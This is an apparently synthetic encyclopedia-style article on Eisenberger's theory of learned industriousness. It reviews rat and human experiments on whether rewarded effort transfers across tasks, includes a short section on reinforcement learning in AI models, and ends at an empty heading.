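# Learned industriousness and the transfer of rewarded effort across tasks

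## What effort, reinforcement and transfer mean

Learned industriousness is a theory in the psychology of learning. It holds that a person who is rewarded for hard work on one task will try harder on an unrelated one. Robert Eisenberger, a psychologist at the University of Delaware, argued that this is true of laboratory animals as well as people. *Learned Industriousness* (Eisenberger, 1992) proposed that effort becomes less unpleasant when reward regularly follows it, and that this change carries over to tasks that were not part of the training.

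Eisenberger started from the everyday observation that some students study harder than equally able classmates in course after course, while some factory workers do only enough to keep their jobs. He thought that learning might explain a good part of such differences. Six decades earlier, the behaviourist John B. Watson had gone much further and traced success in any line of work, even genius, to habits of hard work formed in youth. Eisenberger allowed that Watson may have exaggerated. Developers now train AI models with rewards too, which raises the related question of whether long, laborious tasks would give those models a general tendency to persist.

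### Effort

In people and animals, effort is the felt strain of physical or mental work. Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018) define it in *The Effort Paradox* as a subjective intensification of activity in the service of a goal. Unlike the unpleasantness of a loud noise, effort depends on what someone is doing. To demand more effort, an experimenter can require a rat to press a lever more often, harder, for longer or with finer control, and a teacher can ask a child to learn more words, read faster, make fewer mistakes or solve more complex sums.

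Eisenberger assumed that all these demands produce similar but not identical sensations. If straining at a lever and straining at arithmetic felt nothing alike, there would be no common sensation for reward to attach to, and no obvious reason for training on one to affect the other. The evidence for this assumption is at best suggestive. William James and other early psychologists took the likeness of bodily and mental effort as self-evident, but B. F. Skinner warned that people routinely describe inner experience with words borrowed from the outer world, so part of the likeness may be metaphor. Eisenberger also cited findings that muscular exertion impairs short-term memory and mental arithmetic. These show that bodily fatigue affects thinking, but not that the two kinds of work feel the same.

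### Reinforcement

A reinforcer is an event that strengthens the behaviour it follows, and reinforcement is the process of strengthening. *Training Willpower* gives the example of a child who learns to do a chore without complaint to receive praise. A primary reinforcer works without prior learning, as food does for a hungry rat. A secondary reinforcer acquires its effect through experience, as when a bell that regularly comes before food becomes attractive because it signals food. Inzlicht and colleagues use the bell to explain Eisenberger's central idea, that the sensation of effort could itself become such a signal.

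Extinction is the phase in which a response is no longer rewarded. A rat that has been pressing a lever for food will keep pressing for a while after the food stops, and researchers usually measure persistence by how long or how fast it presses. The ratio requirement is the number of responses required for one reward. A rat that gets a pellet for every ninth press has a ratio requirement of nine and works harder for its food than a rat with a requirement of one.

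The hard-working rat also waits longer between pellets, so if it behaves differently afterwards, the cause might be the effort or the timing of the food. To separate the two, experimenters use a yoked control. Each time the working rat earns a pellet, a partner in another runway receives one free. Both animals get the same food at the same intervals, but only one works for it, so any later difference between them can't come from the food schedule alone.

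### The law of least effort

Before Eisenberger, the best-known principle about effort was that organisms avoid it. The American psychologist Clark Hull stated it in its standard form in 1943. When several courses of action have been rewarded equally and equally often but require different amounts of work, Hull wrote, "the organism will gradually learn to choose the less laborious sequence". Eisenberger calls this the law of least effort; other writers call it the law of least work or of less work. Rats generally follow it, taking the shorter of two runways and the lighter of two levers, and reducing the force of their presses towards the minimum that still produces food.

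The law holds for mental as well as physical work, as Kührt, Graupner and colleagues (2023) note in *Cognitive effort investment* when reviewing the research on people. Having to work for a reward also lowers its value, so people will often take a smaller reward to avoid the work of earning a larger one. Psychologists call this effort discounting.

As Hull worded it, the law applies only when the options bring equal reward. Eisenberger objected that outside the laboratory, animals and people seldom face such a choice, because more work usually brings more or better reward. A student deciding whether to revise for another two hours, for example, is weighing the extra work against the chance of a higher mark. The law cannot predict what the student will do, because it does not specify how much extra reward is worth how much extra work.

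Later models weigh the value of a reward against the unpleasantness of earning it. Eisenberger granted that these models predict behaviour well, but objected that they treat the unpleasantness as fixed, so that effort remains just as disagreeable after a lifetime of well-rewarded hard work. According to the theory of learned industriousness, rewarding effort makes it less unpleasant.

### Why persistence at one task is not industriousness

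The partial reinforcement extinction effect is the finding that responses that earned reward only some of the time last longer once reward ends than responses that earned it every time. Suppose a pigeon earns food for pecking a key on every trial when one colour is on the screen, but on only a quarter of trials when another colour is there. When the food stops, the bird stops pecking sooner on trials with the first colour.

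The partial reinforcement extinction effect looks like a demonstration of learned hard work, and it is one of the best-documented findings in animal learning. *Inhibitory Stimulus–Response Associations Influence the Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect* (Seitz, Stolyarova and Blaisdell, 2024) traces it to a 1939 report by Lloyd Humphreys and explains that it troubled theorists because constant reward should build a stronger habit, and a stronger habit should last longer once rewards stop. Abram Amsel proposed that unrewarded trials produce frustration, which the animal comes to associate with the reward that eventually follows, so that frustration later keeps it responding. E. J. Capaldi proposed that the memory of having gone unrewarded has this effect instead.

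Both accounts have trouble when one animal learns about always-rewarded and sometimes-rewarded colours in the same sessions. Frustration or memory should then carry over from trial to trial and keep the animal responding to every colour, yet Robert Rescorla found in 1999 that pigeons still quit sooner on the reliably rewarded cue. Seitz and colleagues proposed instead that pigeons learn during unrewarded trials to hold back from pecking at a particular colour. On this account, pigeons start extinction with no such restraint towards a colour that was always rewarded. The restraint then builds up fast, and pecking drops steeply. For one of the sometimes-rewarded colours, the experimenters removed the key on unrewarded trials so the birds could not peck it, and the extra persistence did not appear for that colour.

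The same bird kept pecking at one colour and gave up on another, so its persistence was tied to a particular response to a particular cue, and there was no sign that it had become a harder worker in general. Eisenberger makes this point in terms of the response class, the set of actions an animal uses interchangeably to earn the same reward. Amsel's and Capaldi's theories explain why an animal persists in one response class, and Eisenberger did not try to replace those explanations. Industriousness also requires a change in how hard the animal works at a different response. For example, a gambler who keeps feeding coins into a slot machine after a long losing run is persistent, but nobody would expect this to make him work harder at an unrelated task such as a tax return.

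It is also unclear how much the effect matters outside the laboratory. According to *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis* (2013), field research has failed to confirm the advantage of partial reward. In an experiment reported there, people chose the previously rewarded option more often during extinction if its reward had been intermittent, but they had also chosen it less often during training, and that decrease was much larger than the later increase.

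### Near and far transfer

Transfer is carry-over from one task to another. Experiments on learned industriousness test for transfer in two phases. In effort training, subjects earn reward for high or low effort. They then move to a transfer task, a different activity on which the experimenter measures the after-effects of the training. Transfer is near when the second task is the same or very similar, as when a rat goes from one lever to another, and far when the second task is unrelated, as when the rat goes from a lever to a runway.

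The boundary between near and far transfer is loose. The National Research Council's *Learning and Transfer* (2000) reports an educational usage in which near transfer is between two highly similar school tasks and far transfer is from school subjects to life outside school. *An 8-week jump training did not boost effort value* (Stähler, Bieleke and colleagues, 2026) applies the terms to effort, and its example of far transfer is from volleyball to other ball games, which looks rather near by the school standard. According to *When and where do we apply what we learn* (2002), this sort of looseness is why a century of argument has not settled whether far transfer happens. The paper sets out nine dimensions along which two tasks or situations can differ, and concludes that a single figure for the size of far transfer makes no sense. Transfer in a rat moved from lever to runway is therefore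 little evidence of transfer in a child moved from spelling to honesty, or from a classroom to a first job, and each step has to be tested separately.

### Tolerating effort, preferring it, and being able to do the task

A person may do more on the transfer task without having become more industrious. Hull's law is a convenient way to sort the possible explanations.

Someone who has learned to tolerate effort still finds it aversive, but less so than before. Such a person will work hard for a better reward but, as Hull predicted, will choose the easier option when the rewards are equal. Someone who prefers effort will choose the harder option when the rewards are equal or absent, contrary to Hull's prediction. Inzlicht and colleagues allow that learning may give effort a value of its own or merely make it less aversive. A rat that works harder for more food shows only that it tolerates effort,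 so an experimenter has to remove the reward to tell the two apart. *Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor* describes a test of this kind, in which people first earned rewards for effort on a memory task and then chose among easier and harder mathematics problems, knowing that they would receive no further reward.

Effort is also different from ability. Inzlicht and colleagues give the example of a person who knows how to do algebra but fails simple problems for lack of mental effort. In experiments, the greater risk is mistaking ability for effort, since practice at hard problems may make people better at solving problems, and their higher scores can then look like harder work. A similar problem arises when comparing people. Kührt and colleagues report that people who enjoy demanding thought also tend to have higher intelligence scores and better school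 grades, so a good result alone isn't enough to tell whether enjoyment of thinking or intelligence produced it. Difficulty isn't a reliable measure of effort either. People usually work harder when a task gets harder, such as when they have to hold seven items in memory instead of three, but they stop trying if the demand rises too far or the reward is too small.

A study by Stähler and colleagues shows that skill at a task can improve without a change in how much people like effort or how much they choose to make. They assigned 62 young adults either to eight weeks of intense jump training, with three sessions a week, or to a control group that kept to its normal routine. Before and after, everyone rode a stationary bicycle. They rated how much they liked exerting themselves at set workloads, on a scale from −5 to +5, and later rode for ten minutes at whatever intensity they chose. By the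 end, the trained group could jump higher, but its members liked exertion no more than before and did not choose to ride harder. Participants were paid for taking part, regardless of how hard they jumped, so the result weighs more against a general benefit of exercise than against Eisenberger's claim about rewarded effort.

### Reinforcement learning in AI models

In AI, reinforcement learning adjusts a model by scoring its attempts at tasks. *Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) describes what is now the standard form for language models. The model receives a problem with a checkable answer and writes a response, an automatic checker scores the response 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not, and the training program alters the model's internal numbers so that high-scoring responses become more likely. In a common variant, which *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason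 with Tools* (2026) sets out, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the program weights each one by subtracting the group's average score and dividing by the standard deviation. If one attempt in five succeeds, the average is 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.4, so the success gets a weight of +2 and each failure −0.5. The same weight applies to every token, or fragment of text, in the attempt. As *RISE* (2026) points out, the update therefore does not distinguish steps that helped from those that were irrelevant or harmful. Training strengthens whatever computation produced the successful attempt. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of a system rewarded for picking up trash, in which the reward reinforces the routines for recognising trash, seeking it and putting it away. None of this depends on the model feeling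 strain, so effort in an AI model means only the measurable work it does before stopping, in tokens, steps or attempts.

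## Eisenberger's theory that effort itself can acquire reward value

Eisenberger proposed that the sensation of effort, such as the strain a rat feels when pressing a stiff lever, can become a secondary reinforcer, like a bell that signals food.

Eisenberger proposed that demanding work of any kind, whether it requires speed, force or concentration, produces a similar sensation of effort. When reward regularly follows demanding work, according to the theory, this sensation gains secondary reward value, as a bell does when food regularly follows it. The reward value offsets part of the original unpleasantness of effort. Because other demanding tasks produce much the same sensation, they become less unpleasant too, even if the animal has never been rewarded for them.

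Parts of the theory had precedents in the work of Kenneth Spence and O. H. Mowrer, among others, who held that animals steer towards whatever they associate most strongly with reward, which can include sensations from their own movements. Eisenberger added that effort is a basic dimension of those sensations and that reward very readily changes how appealing effort is. He therefore expected the effects of rewarded effort to transfer between tasks. A rat can't use a lever-pressing habit in a runway, but running also takes effort, so any appeal that effort gained at the lever could carry over.

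According to the theory, rewarding easy work also makes low effort attractive and reduces some of the attraction that high effort had gained. Eisenberger suspected that this happens on psychiatric wards, where staff may praise a depressed patient for combing their hair after several days without doing so, or tell a patient how good they look after an attendant has helped them dress. He thought that praise for so little effort might help to keep patients inactive.

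If rats trained on hard work later outperform rats trained on easy work, the hard training may have made one group more industrious, or the easy training may have made the other group less so. To find out which, an experimenter has to add an untrained group or test every animal before training.

### Effort stays unpleasant, but less so

Eisenberger proposed an addendum to Hull's law of least effort. He proposed that an animal rewarded for hard work still prefers the easier of two equally rewarded tasks, but will do more extra work than before for a given amount of extra reward.

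Suppose a rat values each option at the number of food pellets it earns minus k times the effort it takes, where k is how unpleasant the rat finds each unit of effort. Suppose also that the hard option takes 3 units of effort and the easy option takes 1.

| Pay and unpleasantness | Value of hard option | Value of easy option | Rat's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard pays 2 pellets, easy pays 1; k = 0.6 | 2 − 1.8 = 0.2 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 | Easy |
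| Hard pays 2 pellets, easy pays 1; k = 0.4 | 2 − 1.2 = 0.8 | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 | Hard |
| Both pay 1 pellet; k = 0.4 | 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 | Easy |

If the rewards are unequal, the rat switches to the hard option once k drops below 0.5. If they are equal, the easy option is better by 2k, so the rat keeps choosing it as long as k is above zero. In older models of choice, k could also have been lower for a particular response, such as pressing one lever. Eisenberger claimed that rewarding hard work lowers k for a broad range of tasks at once.

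*The pleasure of effort* presents a newer, stronger version of the theory, in which learned industriousness is an acquired tendency to seek effort, and people can come to value effort positively even when it brings no outside benefit. This version needs its own evidence. In the illustration, k would be below zero, and the rat would choose the hard option when both options gave the same reward.

Even the milder version leaves open what has changed inside the rat. Reward might make effort feel less unpleasant, or it might leave the unpleasantness unchanged and add something pleasant. *Training Willpower* treats these as two separate mechanisms, and Stähler and colleagues draw the same distinction. The rat's choices alone can't show which mechanism is at work, because cutting k from 0.6 to 0.4 has exactly the same effect on them as keeping k at 0.6 and adding a bonus of 0.2 for each unit of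 effort.

In an experiment reported in *Breaking Procrastination Down* (2026), participants who received feedback as they completed parts of a task reported finding their effort more rewarding than other participants did. They did not report exerting more effort, so the effect looks more like a bonus than a reduced effort cost. The paper attributes the result to associations that people had formed long before, since a single session is too short for the gradual learning that Eisenberger described. Stähler and colleagues cite a study by Bernacer and colleagues that comes closer to showing a lasting change in k. After inactive people followed a three-month programme of light exercise, the effort involved counted for less in their decisions. The study tested only exercise, so it cannot show whether the change extended to other kinds of work.

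Eisenberger's premise that effort is normally unpleasant has held up well for mental work. David, Vassena and Bijleveld (2024) pooled ratings from 4,670 people on 358 tasks and found a strong association between mental effort and negative feeling. People gave both ratings on the same questionnaire straight after a task, which may have inflated the association somewhat.

### Whether different kinds of hard work feel alike

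The illustration uses one k for every task, which assumes that frequency, force, duration, precision and mental difficulty all feel partly alike. This assumption is the most doubtful part of the theory. Eisenberger called the sensations "similar, although not completely substitutable". If they were fully interchangeable, rewarding a child for speed would improve the child's accuracy as much as rewarding accuracy would.

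One of Eisenberger's experiments, with learning-disabled children, suggests that the kind of effort rewarded in one task carries over to others. The children earned points for reading accurately, for reading fast, or for merely finishing. Afterwards, those rewarded for accuracy produced more accurate drawings and stories than the others, while those rewarded for speed wrote their stories faster. As evidence that physical effort carries over to mental effort, Eisenberger relied on a 1981 study by Boyagian and Nation. Students who had earned rewards for pressing a pad hard later solved anagrams faster than students who had pressed it lightly, even though a new experimenter tested them in a different place. Eisenberger called this evidence preliminary.

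This explanation is circular if the only evidence that two kinds of effort feel alike is that training carries over between them, because the likeness is supposed to explain the carry-over. The children might simply have learned that adults in that school wanted accuracy. Showing that the two kinds of effort feel alike requires evidence other than transfer experiments.

The philosopher Bermúdez argues in *What is the feeling of effort about?* that sprinting and memorising a ten-digit number involve the same feeling, that of resisting an impulse to stop, even though the strain of sprinting is in the legs and the strain of memorising has no particular location. As evidence, he cites an experiment in which Lansing and Banzett paralysed four volunteers, including themselves, with a drug and had them try as hard as they could to move. The volunteers could not locate the effort in the muscles they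 were trying to use, and several described it as mental.

If Bermúdez is right, pressing a lever and doing sums share a core experience of effort that could acquire reward value. Muscle tension and bodily location would be additions that vary by task, which would explain why the sensations are only partly interchangeable. But four people under a paralysing drug are weak evidence for a claim about ordinary work. When muscles do send feedback, it may be the most noticeable part of the experience, and a rat might learn to associate food with that feedback and little else.

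Preston and Wegner, in *The Eureka Error* (2007), found that people can mistake physical effort for mental effort. Twenty-six students took turns solving anagrams with a partner in the next room, squeezing a handgrip whenever a red dot appeared. In a surprise memory test, they wrongly remembered solving some of their partner's anagrams. This happened with 10.5% of the anagrams for which they had squeezed during the problem and let go as the solution appeared, compared with 2.8% to 6.2% for other patterns of squeezing. They seem to have mistaken the effort of squeezing for the effort of thinking, but the lowest rate came from squeezing throughout, so the error depended on when the effort eased and not just on how much there was.

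A brain imaging study gave more mixed results. In *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying subjective valuation of effort costs*, Chong, Apps and colleagues (2017) trained 34 people on a mental task, switching attention between streams of letters, and a physical one, gripping a handle. In the scanner, participants chose between an easy option worth one credit and harder options worth up to ten. Many of the same brain regions tracked the value of both kinds of offer, though the amygdala did so only for mental effort. A model with a separate k for each kind of effort fitted people's choices better than one with a single k for both. The best formula for gripping was the reward minus k times the square of the effort, much like the pellet example, while the best formula for mental effort had a different shape. A person's two k values were only weakly correlated, at 0.22, which was not distinguishable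 from zero with so few people.

Other comparisons between people are also inconclusive. Bermúdez cites a 2018 study by Lopez-Gamundi and Wardle in which people who chose harder mental tasks also tended to choose harder physical ones. *Major depression symptom severity associations with willingness to exert effort* reports a correlation of just 0.053 between mental and physical effort costs, with a plausible range from −0.240 to 0.345, which leaves the question open. Mental effort itself may not be a single thing. *Is it cognitive effort you measure?* covers six studies with 663 people and finds no correlation above 0.1 among three common measures of it. The three tests may require different kinds of effort, or they may be poor measures. One of them scores people's reasoning, which depends on ability as well as willingness.

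These correlations bear on the theory only indirectly. A strong person with little schooling may find lifting easy and arithmetic miserable, but a history of reward could still make both more bearable than they would otherwise be. Eisenberger's question is whether lowering k for one kind of work also lowers it for another.

Two further lines of research, which manipulate effort or the brain directly, have each given mixed results. Eisenberger pointed out that bodily fatigue impairs thinking, and Bermúdez adds that earlier mental effort reduces people's ability to keep up physical effort. But in the pilot experiment in *The Impact of Cognitive and Physical Effort Exertion on Physical Effort Decisions*, mental exertion did not make people less willing to accept physically demanding offers. Periche-Tomas, Husain and colleagues (2026) report in their review, *Neurochemical drivers of effort*,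 that reducing the action of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in motivation, made rats less willing to make physical effort but not mental effort. They attribute the difference largely to how the experiments were done, and conclude that dopamine supports both kinds of effort in humans.

The evidence makes it plausible that bodily and mental effort overlap somewhat, but it does not establish that the overlap is large enough, or noticeable enough to the animal, for the effects of reward to transfer from one to the other.

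### What the theory predicts and what would count against it

Eisenberger drew several predictions from the theory that experimenters can test without measuring the sensation itself:

- Reward for hard work on one task should make people and animals work faster at a different task, and continue longer once reward stops. This should happen whether the training demanded more responses, more force, more precision or harder thinking.
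- They should more often choose a large reward for hard work over a small reward for little work, but still take the easier option when the rewards are equal.
- The effect should depend on reward following effort. Free food should not produce it, and neither should hard work that ends only in failure.
- Training should carry over most strongly to the same kind of demand, as from speed in reading to speed in writing.
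- The effect should grow with the amount of training, and also vary with the cues, the variety of tasks and the labels people give them.
- Long experience of reward for hard work should leave lasting differences between individuals.

The theory would be especially weakened if its third prediction failed. If rats that waited a long time for free food became as willing to work as rats that had worked for it, the sensation of effort would not have caused the change. Amsel's theory, in which animals get used to frustration, would explain the result better.

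Other failures would be easier to explain away. Rats cannot report how strenuous a task feels, so if training does not transfer, a defender of the theory can always reply that the two kinds of effort were too different. Eisenberger's position on pain and noise is similarly hard to refute. He allowed that learning to tolerate them might produce industriousness, but only if the animal's adjustment is a voluntary response that it experiences as effortful. A fair test would require researchers to decide in advance which tasks feel alike.

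*Computational modelling reveals distinct patterns of cognitive and physical motivation* reports a result that comes close to a counterexample. Elite rowers accepted physically demanding offers more often than non-rowers at some of the higher levels of effort, but the groups did not differ in their willingness to make mental effort. The rowers' years of hard training presumably brought them wins and praise, so on Eisenberger's theory they should also have become somewhat more willing to make mental effort. The study is a limited test, because people who mind exertion less may be the ones who take up rowing, and a comparison of 40 people could miss a small benefit. Still, the result suggests that long experience of one kind of hard work does not necessarily make a person industrious in general.

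### Lasting differences between individuals

Eisenberger argued that often rewarding children for hard work in many different activities could make them industrious in the long term. This claim goes well beyond what the usual experiment tests, since the training lasts a few sessions and the test follows soon after.

Some of Eisenberger's evidence came from an experiment using two ways that laboratories feed rats. Some laboratories put the food on the cage floor, while others put it in a hopper outside the cage, so that the rats have to gnaw it through wire mesh. Eisenberger and his colleagues first trained rats to run down a runway for food. They then fed them in their home cages by one of these methods for 9 or 27 days, returned them to the runway, and gave them one rewarded run before stopping the food. After 27 days, the hopper-fed rats ran more during extinction than the floor-fed rats,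 but after 9 days the feeding method made no difference. The effect carried over from the cages to the runway even though they were in very different rooms. It evidently takes time to build up, but the experiment does not show that it lasts for months or years.

As evidence from people, Eisenberger cited questionnaires and case studies of exceptionally hard workers in various jobs. Almost all of these workers had been strongly rewarded as children for high performance in a variety of tasks. But hard-working parents may both reward effort and pass on a diligent temperament, and plenty of less diligent people may have had similar childhoods.

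In 1985, Eisenberger and Shank measured students' work ethic with a questionnaire and then gave some of them effort training on difficult mathematics and perceptual problems. All the students then tried anagrams whose solutions were words they did not know, and they had an opportunity to cheat. Among students without training, those with a strong work ethic kept trying almost twice as long before cheating as those with a weak one. Effort training substantially lengthened the time for students with a weak work ethic but had no reliable effect on those with a strong one. Eisenberger took the resemblance between a strong work ethic and recent effort training as a sign that the work ethic comes partly from past rewards. The resemblance is suggestive, but a strong work ethic could have different origins and still make students persist.

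Later researchers applied the idea to addiction. In *Pretreatment task persistence predicts smoking cessation outcome*, Brandon, Herzog and colleagues (2003) reasoned that people with little history of reward for effort would find it harder to quit smoking. Earlier work had found smokers less persistent than non-smokers, and Brandon and colleagues found that smokers' persistence at a task before treatment predicted whether they quit. Persistence therefore seems stable enough to matter outside the laboratory. But either an inherited temperament or a childhood of rewarded effort could produce this link, so it does not show where the persistence came from.

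## Rewarded effort and later persistence on a different task

Temperament and upbringing are hard to tell apart in smokers, but experimenters can choose which rats or students must work hard for a reward. In the late 1960s, psychologists began testing how this training affects work on a different task.

### Runways and levers

Wenrich, Eckman and colleagues (1967), in *A trans-response effect of partial reinforcement*, trained eight rats to run an L-shaped maze for food pellets. Some rats found food at the end of every run, and the others on only some runs (one in 15, according to Eisenberger's later summary). All eight then learned to press a lever that delivered food at every press. The experimenters then cut off the food and counted presses until each rat met a three-minute criterion for giving up. The rats that had run more for their food pressed the lever more times before they quit.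 All the rats had the same lever training, so the difference came from either the maze or chance, and with only eight rats chance is a serious possibility.

Attempts to repeat the result had mixed outcomes. Woods and Brooks (1977), in *Extinction of a continuously rewarded barpressing response following continuous or partial reinforcement*, used the same order of tasks and again found that rats rewarded for only some of their runs kept pressing longer. But Rashotte had found no such effect in two experiments in 1971, and neither did Young, Favret and Keyes (1975), in *Resistance to extinction as a function of reinforcement schedule*, with 64 rats. On rewarded runs in the 1975 experiment, the reward was a lever in the goal box that the rat could press ten times for sucrose. How long the rats kept pressing after the sucrose stopped depended on how regularly pressing had been rewarded, but not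 on how regularly running had been. However, these rats practised running and pressing together, so they had a chance to learn what to expect from each, whereas Wenrich's rats had finished with the maze before they encountered the lever.

McCuller, Wong and Amsel (1976), in *Transfer of persistence from fixed-ratio barpress training to runway extinction*, suspected that the conflict came from the way experimenters teach lever pressing. Experimenters reward the rat first for moving towards the lever, then for facing it, and then for touching it, and the rat makes many fruitless trips to the food cup in the process. Every rat therefore gets some practice at persisting, which could hide the effect of earlier runway training. McCuller and colleagues instead taught lever pressing first and tested persistence in the runway, because rats need much less teaching to run.

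In the first experiment, ten rats pressed a lever for food while the requirement rose in steps from 10 presses per pellet to 100. Ten control rats sat in a similar box for the same length of time with the lever withdrawn, and ate the same kind of pellets in their home cages. All 20 rats then ran down a runway once a day, for 12 rewarded runs and 24 unrewarded ones. On the unrewarded runs, the lever-trained rats ran faster than the controls over every section of the runway except the last, where the difference was not statistically significant. Since the control rats had never earned food in the box, any experience of earning food, however easy, might have produced the result.

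The second experiment compared four groups of rats, 44 in all, that eventually had to press a lever 10, 40, 80 or 120 times per pellet. Every rat earned four pellets a day for 50 days, so the number of rewards was equal. All the groups ran equally fast while there was food in the runway. Once the food stopped, rats with a higher lever requirement slowed down less. The differences between groups were significant for the start of the run and for total speed, but not for the other sections. (Eisenberger's review describes the comparison as 15 presses against one, but the original experiments tested neither.) An orderly effect across four groups is more convincing than a single difference between two. But more presses also take more time, and this experiment had no yoked group to separate the effect of extra work from that of extra waiting.

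The effect was strongest at the start of the runway, which is also a reason for caution. The same experimenter lifted each rat from its home cage just before every lever session and every run. McCuller and colleagues suggested that the rats might have learned to persist when they were lifted out, which would explain why the effect was strongest there. If so, the lever and runway tasks were more alike than they appear.

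Wong and Amsel (1976), in *Prior fixed ratio training and durable persistence in rats*, retested the same 44 rats after a two-month break. All the rats now earned food for every ten presses, and then the food stopped. Wong and Amsel measured start speed, which is one divided by the seconds before the first press. It averaged 0.40 in rats that had previously needed 120 presses per pellet, 0.37 after 80 presses, 0.33 after 40 and 0.25 after 10. These differences were not significant in a standard analysis. Wong and Amsel argued that four groups would fall into this order by chance only once in 24 times, or about 4%, but that calculation ignores how much the rats within each group varied.

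The rats then returned to the runway for 12 rewarded runs and a second extinction. The groups again differed significantly only at the start of the run. This was the same measure that had separated them the first time, so the result is more convincing than one significant difference among five measures would normally be. By then, more than four months had passed since the groups had last faced different requirements. Few other experiments on rewarded effort followed their subjects for nearly as long.

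Rats rewarded for high effort on one task also work faster on the next while it is still rewarded. In a 1979 experiment, Eisenberger, Carlson, Guile and Shapiro first had rats press a lever, rewarding them at varying intervals, until their pressing was steady. Some rats then earned food in a runway for every round trip, others for every fifth, and a third group had no runway training. Back at the lever, the rats that had made five trips per pellet pressed faster than both other groups. They also pressed faster than they had before the runway training, so the difference cannot be explained solely by easy food reducing the other rats' effort.

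The effect extended to learning a new response. In another 1979 study, with Carlson and Frank, Eisenberger fed rats for every press or for every ninth press and then taught them to make round trips in a runway. The rats that had pressed nine times per reward ran at a higher rate. In 1989 Eisenberger and other colleagues tested the effect under punishment, giving rats occasional electric shocks while they pressed a lever for food. Rats that had earlier made five runway trips per pellet slowed down less than those that had made one.

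### Separating force from the number of responses

All these experiments increased effort by requiring more responses per reward. A rat that must make five trips for each pellet gets nothing on the first four, so it gets used to going unrewarded as well as to working. Amsel's frustration theory would therefore predict much the same results.

A stiffer lever would avoid the problem if every press earned food, but rats often press too weakly. If a rat at a stiff lever makes two weak presses before one that counts, it has pressed three times for its pellet, while a rat at a light lever has pressed once. Any later difference between them could come from the number of presses rather than the force required.

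Eisenberger, Carlson, Guile and Shapiro solved this by yoking each rat at a stiff lever to a partner at a light one. Whenever the first rat pressed too weakly, they added a press to its partner's requirement. In the example, the partner would also have to press three times for its pellet. Both rats would then make the same number of presses per reward, but the rat at the stiff lever would press much harder.

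Before any lever training, the experimenters rewarded all the rats for round trips in a runway, which gave a baseline. After the lever training, they returned the rats to the runway and stopped the food. The rats that had pressed hard kept making trips at a substantially higher rate than those that had pressed lightly. In a version of the experiment where trips were still rewarded with food, the hard-pressing rats also outran a group with no lever training. In a further study, the advantage lasted over several sessions. The hard-pressing rats ran faster on each trip and paused for less time between trips.

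The rats with the stiff lever had not needed more presses or more time to earn their food, so neither the number of presses nor the wait explains why they ran more. Stronger forelegs are also unlikely to explain it. These rat experiments suit Eisenberger's purpose best because they come closest to changing only effort.

### Gnawing, digging and exercise

Rats can also get effort training from the way they eat. In *Maintenance-feeding effort affects instrumental performance*, Eisenberger, Masterson and Over (1982) compared rats that gnawed their food through wire mesh in their home cages with rats that ate it off the floor. (In one place in his review, Eisenberger credits this study to a different paper from the same year.) The rats had made 43 rewarded runs before the feeding methods diverged. To test their claim that the effect takes time to build up, Eisenberger and colleagues correctly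 compared the gap between the two methods after 9 days with the gap after 27. However, gnawing food through mesh presumably takes longer than eating it off the floor, so the rats may have adapted to slow meals as well as to hard ones.

In a more recent study, *Contingency-based emotional resilience*, Lambert, Hyer and colleagues (2014) hid pieces of sweet cereal in mounds of bedding for rats to dig up. They buried the pieces deeper as training went on, and after four weeks the rats had to dig almost to the bottom. Each control rat spent the same time in the arena as a digging partner and, from the second week, ate the same number of pieces, which lay in the open. Lambert and colleagues report that in their laboratory's earlier studies, rats trained to dig had persisted longer at a new problem they could not solve. In a maze where one of several wells had held food, the diggers also approached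 that well sooner and spent more time at it after the food was gone.

In the 2014 experiment, 34 rats learned a similar maze and then found the well empty. The rats trained to dig for food searched in a more targeted way and interrupted fewer bouts of grooming, which Lambert and colleagues took as a sign of lower anxiety. These results are harder to attribute to learned industriousness. The researchers had predicted that trained rats would respond flexibly to the missing food, whereas in the earlier maze study they had treated staying close to the empty well as the adaptive response. The controls also did almost nothing for their food, so the trained rats had more control over their rewards as well as harder work. Separating the effects of control and effort would require a group that dug only a little for each piece of food.

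Laurence, Labuschagne and colleagues (2015), in *Regular Exercise Enhances Task-Based Industriousness in Laboratory Rats*, trained rats with exercise, without rewarding their effort. Eight rats spent 20 minutes a day, five days a week, in a plastic running ball. The experimenters made them run for four of those minutes and let them choose whether to run for the rest. Eight control rats spent the same time in an enclosure with a ball fixed in place. The exercise lasted seven weeks, and the tests began about halfway through.

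Over six weeks of tests, the exercised rats collected 14,593 food rewards, and the control rats collected 10,643. The exercised rats also spent more time working fruit out of a rubber toy and got the first piece sooner. A week after the exercise ended, both groups were given a lever for the first time. Seven of the eight exercised rats learned to use it regularly, compared with three of the eight controls. That difference was not statistically significant, but the exercised rats earned significantly more food from the lever. They also climbed a barrier for a larger reward more often.

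Some of the results suggest that exercise changed something other than willingness to work. In the simplest test, rats ran laps of a maze for two pellets at a time. The exercised rats averaged 32 laps in five minutes and the controls 29, which was not a reliable difference. The exercised rats did better when one arm of the maze held six pellets and the other held two, though the six pellets took no more effort to reach. Choosing the better arm requires learning where it is, and Laurence and colleagues acknowledge that exercise may have improved learning and memory. They also consider better fitness, better mood and greater hunger as explanations, although they adjusted the rats' food to keep the groups at equal weight.

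Laurence and colleagues note that Eisenberger's theory does not explain why unrewarded exercise should have these effects. The theory could explain them if running was its own reward, and each week the rats did spend more of their free time running. But the experiment did not measure whether they enjoyed it, so it is poor evidence for or against the theory. In people, Stähler and colleagues found no such benefit from jump training.

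Rick, Donaire and colleagues (2018), in *Can Surprising Nonreward and Adjunctive Behavior Influence Each Other?*, looked for transfer between a runway and an exercise wheel and found little. Sixteen rats first ran down the runway for food, which came on either every trial or half the trials. They then spent 30 sessions in a box with a wheel, where a pellet arrived every minute whatever they did. The rats rewarded on half the trials ran slightly more in the wheel, but the groups differed significantly in only one session. A second experiment, which began with the wheel and ended with extinction in the runway, showed no transfer. Rick and colleagues were testing Amsel's theory of frustration, and wheel running did not earn food in either experiment. Eisenberger's theory makes no clear prediction about such a case, so these results count against easy transfer of persistence more than against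 learned industriousness.

### Students and difficult problems

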